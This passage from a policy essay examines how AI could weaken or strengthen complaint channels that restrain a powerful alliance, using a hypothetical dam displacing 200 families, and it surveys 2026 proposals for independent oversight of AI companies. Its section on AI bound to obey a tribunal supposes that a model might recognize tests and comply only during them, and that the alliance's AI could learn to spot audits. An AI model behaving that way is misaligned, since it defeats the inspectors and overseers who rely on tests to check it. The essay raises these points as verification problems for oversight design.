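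If these arguments are right, AI could weaken several of the restraints that Thompson and others described. The leader in Myerson's model set up a court because he needed his captains to trust him, and he would not need one for an army of machines. A published finding also cannot encourage an engineer to object to a dam if AI has taken over her job.

One good reason for doubt is that the effect of oil is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and did not find that dependence on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is.

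Another objection is that people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Some work may also still need people. If AI makes everything else cheap, those tasks could limit production, and the people who do them could bargain hard. People might also use their own AI advisers to notice and resist a loss of influence. A coup would be difficult as long as courts, rival parties and other branches of government had AI systems as good as the plotters'.

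Most of these objections are about the hegemon's own country, where people have votes and property. The families in the valley have no vote in the alliance, and the alliance never needed their labor or taxes, so they have no such leverage to lose. AI matters to them mainly through its effect on the outsiders who have pressured institutions on behalf of people like them.

| Who could apply pressure | What they could withhold | How AI might change this |
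|---|---|---|
| A legislature that funds the institution, like the US Congress before the World Bank created its Inspection Panel | Money | Income from AI could replace it |
| Foreign courts, like the European judges in *Kadi* and *Schrems II* | Enforcement, data and access to a market | Europe might come to need the hegemon's AI more than the hegemon needs Europe |
| The institution's own staff | Their work | AI could do more of it |
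| The hegemon's voters | Re-election | Little change while elections stay free, but AI could shape what voters learn about the valley |

### Expert help for poor complainants

AI could also make complaining far more effective. A farmer who cannot read could describe what happened to her in her own language, and an AI system could turn her account into a complaint that meets every eligibility rule. It could remind her of deadlines like the one that kept an American prisoner out of court in *Woodford v. Ngo*, and explain what she would give up by signing a waiver like Barrick's. At Porgera no claimant used the company's fund to hire a lawyer, so even a mediocre AI adviser with no ties to Barrick might have helped.

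There is some evidence that this works in easier conditions. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied complaints about financial companies that Americans sent to a federal consumer agency, and found that those probably drafted with the help of AI were more likely to win some relief. The advantage may shrink once everybody's complaint is well written, and companies can use AI to write better refusals.

Investigations would become cheaper as well. Meta promised in 2024 to give its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. If an AI review cost a hypothetical one dollar per appeal, reviewing all 558,235 appeals from 2024 would use less than 2 percent of one year's funding. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board expects that AI could also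 help Meta explain its decisions better and moderate content in languages it now handles poorly, but warns that the change needs independent oversight.

Perhaps the largest gain would come from reading complaints together. An AI system could search millions of them for common causes, including ones that fit none of the institution's headings. It could then counter individualization by telling the woman without a heating allowance that thousands of other married women had the same problem and, if they agreed, putting her in touch with them.

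Whether any of this happens depends largely on who controls the AI. The models in the Oversight Board's test were less likely to help people criticize repressive governments, and a hegemon could make its own models less likely to help people criticize the hegemon. If the farmer's only source of legal advice is a system the alliance owns, she cannot easily find out what advice it withheld. She would be safer with a model from a rival country, or one that a local organization runs on its own computers. Bhattacharya also notes in *Meta’s Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge* that AI tools are leaving behind people who do not speak English. Many of the people who most need help with a complaint are in that group.

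A hegemon might have its own reasons to accept some restraint. It could still need foreign chips, electricity, minerals and military bases. It would also want other governments to trust its systems in hospitals and armies. Those governments might hesitate if nobody could challenge what the systems did, much as lenders hesitated to trust English kings before 1688. Voters in the alliance's member countries might also care about the valley, especially if AI makes it easy for them to hear from the families directly.

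### A channel that concedes only small things

Suppose the alliance opens a complaint channel run entirely by AI. Each of the 200 families gets a private conversation, an apology for the disruption and a same-day payment, whether or not it has a title deed, but the reservoir still fills on schedule.

This is much better for the families than the bank's office, which took two years and paid only 80 of them. But the alliance has given up only a little money, so the channel restrains nobody. It would reassure the alliance's citizens and staff, and any family that mainly wanted compensation. A family that wanted to stay would probably come to find the courtesy insulting.

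Only the alliance could see all the conversations, so outsiders would struggle to check whether it treated people equally. Researchers could adapt Chen and colleagues' experiment by filing pairs of complaints that were identical except that one complainant hinted at organizing the neighbors. If that complainant regularly received more, the alliance would be using the channel to pay for silence. The alliance's AI might learn to recognize the tests, but real families could also pool their records and compare offers.

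The alliance could abolish this channel whenever it liked, but it has little reason to close one that costs it so little.

### A channel with outsiders behind it

Now suppose the alliance depends on four other countries for chipmaking machines, memory chips, minerals and electricity. Its treaty with them creates an independent tribunal, open to anyone the alliance's systems harm. If the alliance ignores a ruling for 90 days, the four countries can stop supplying it. The tribunal orders the alliance to lower the dam.

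This channel can restrain the alliance as long as the threat is credible, which depends on whether the countries' supplies can replace one another. Suppose each of the four countries has an 80 percent chance of acting. If the alliance needs all four suppliers, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. If the alliance can manage with any one supplier, all four have to act together, and the chance falls to 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Both figures assume that the countries decide independently, but a country may hold back if it expects the other three to take over its business.

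The alliance could also stockpile machines or use its AI to design replacements. Either would leave it as free as Charles I was once he had made peace. The four countries might also use their threat only in disputes about their own citizens or exports, as Myerson's captains looked after only themselves. The treaty would have to guarantee standing to people of any nationality, and even then the suppliers would have to be willing to lose money over 200 families they had never met.

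The channel would reassure the suppliers' governments and publics, and the families would have some reason to trust it after the first ruling that hurt the alliance. Inspectors could easily measure the height of a dam, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an AI system had quietly stopped giving loans to families who complained, so the treaty would have to give them access to the system's records. The alliance could not abolish the channel on its own without risking its supplies, but it could wait until it no longer needed those supplies and abolish the channel then.

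### A channel that the hegemon's AI obeys

In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of the Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Her title refers to Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any orders he gave later.

An AI hegemon might be able to bind itself to a tribunal's rulings. Suppose the alliance trains its AI systems to obey the tribunal. If the tribunal rules against the reservoir, the systems refuse to close the gates, even if the alliance's leaders insist. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend building AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup. Unlike the other two channels, this one could restrain the alliance even when the decision was extremely valuable to the alliance and no outsider could punish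 it.

Outsiders would find it very hard to verify that the AI system running the dam would obey rulings. They would first need to check which system was in use, which they could do by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with that of an approved model. A match would show only that nobody had swapped the model, not how it would behave in situations inspectors never tried or whether someone had trained it to make an exception for one leader. Inspectors could test it with simulated rulings, but a model that recognized a test might obey only during tests. They would also have to be sure that the alliance had no other way to close the gates, such as sending an engineer.

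Whoever controls the training could abolish the channel by retraining the models. To prevent this, the alliance could require the tribunal and several foreign governments to approve any change to the models. It could still try to choose friendly judges, so the rules for appointing them would matter as much as the software. If the judges were beyond anyone's influence, a mistaken or corrupt ruling could harm people who had nowhere else to complain.

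If outsiders could verify the arrangement, almost everyone would have good reason to be reassured. An unverified version would be the most dangerous of the three, because people might stop watching an institution they believed could not disobey. The alliance would also need a reason to bind itself. Outsiders are most likely to be able to give it one early on, while it still needs their chips or electricity, so the second kind of channel might be the best way to get the third.

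### Proposals to oversee AI companies in 2026

The actual proposals are much more modest, and most of them were not designed as complaint channels. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body in September 2026 that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Speakers in a discussion published by Lawfare said that Anthropic's chief executive preferred a model closer to aviation regulation, and that OpenAI's preferred one closer to the rules for nuclear technology.

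FINRA also runs an arbitration service where investors can bring claims against their brokers. The plan Rubio-Licht describes borrows the idea of an industry body but focuses on testing models, so it would give people harmed by a model no comparable service.

That same month the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The companies should not own the evaluators or tie payment to their findings, and the evaluators should control what they publish. They would examine serious incidents of harm as well as the models. This could resemble an inquiry without a complainant, which suits harms caused by a rule, but an affected person would have no right to request one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed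 system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

On 1 October the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to a short news item, Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the Board argued that any oversight body must have a diverse membership, not work in isolation, and be independent of the companies it oversees.

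Two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), had set out more detailed conditions in July in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They want a body that makes binding decisions, publishes its reasons and draws members from around the world. Companies should not be able to take back its funding, and members should serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. The body should judge companies by standards they cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law.

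Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's arrangements incomplete by these criteria. Anthropic has a trust whose appointees hold a majority on its board, but the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year, and shareholders can override it in some circumstances. The company has also published a "constitution" describing how its model Claude should behave, but a user who thinks Claude has broken it has nobody independent to complain to. Nossel objects in the Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the constitution gives Claude's users no rights and no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims.

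The Board's members have an interest in this argument, because the Board needs new funders. Carozza (2026) announced in *What We're Working on Next* that the Board was expanding its work to the wider technology industry, with a focus on AI. But Meta has to approve the necessary changes to the Board's legal documents. According to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, the Board began talks with Meta about the changes in late 2025, and some AI companies had privately signalled interest. Meta had not agreed by the following spring.

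Meta had readily changed the documents before, when the Board's trust wanted to fund a European body for content disputes. Work for AI companies is more sensitive because Meta competes with them and, over five years, has briefed the Board's members on confidential details of its systems. Its hesitation may therefore be ordinary commercial caution, but the Board, which is meant to be independent of Meta, still needs Meta's permission to work for anyone else.

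Companies have abandoned weaker bodies quickly. Schuett notes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that Google closed an AI advisory council after about a week, and that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned. They left in 2022 over a plan for drones armed with Tasers, which Axon then put on hold. The resignations had some effect because Axon sells to police departments, which have to answer to the public.

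An article in Just Security proposes several bodies instead of one, including oversight boards, civil society watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils". This would make it harder for a company to silence all its critics, but these bodies would still need some way to make the company act on their criticism.

| Proposal | What it would examine | What an affected foreigner could do |
|---|---|---|
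| Industry standards body | Models before their release | Nothing, under the reported plan |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, safeguards and serious incidents | Tell an evaluator, who need not act |
| A body like the Oversight Board | A company's specific decisions | Appeal, if it copies the Board's procedure |
| User councils | Probably how companies treat users | Take part, if the council includes foreign users |

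People outside the richest countries have made their own demands. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters on AI oversight from 2026. One came from a project that his organization helps lead, and its 84 signatories were mostly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from the global majority, meaning Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live. It called for oversight centred on human rights and warned that the race to build AI was worsening existing inequalities. Another, addressed to the US government, was signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. Pielemeier found that few people had signed more than one letter. The employees have some leverage as long as their companies need them, but the signatories of the human rights letter must rely mostly on argument.

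Even the most generous of these proposals might not help the families in the valley. An appeals body modelled on the Oversight Board would hear from a company's users, and detailed designs for appeals against AI companies also have to specify who can appeal. The families never opened an account with the company whose model planned the reservoir. Their government rented the system, so the company could tell them to complain to their government.
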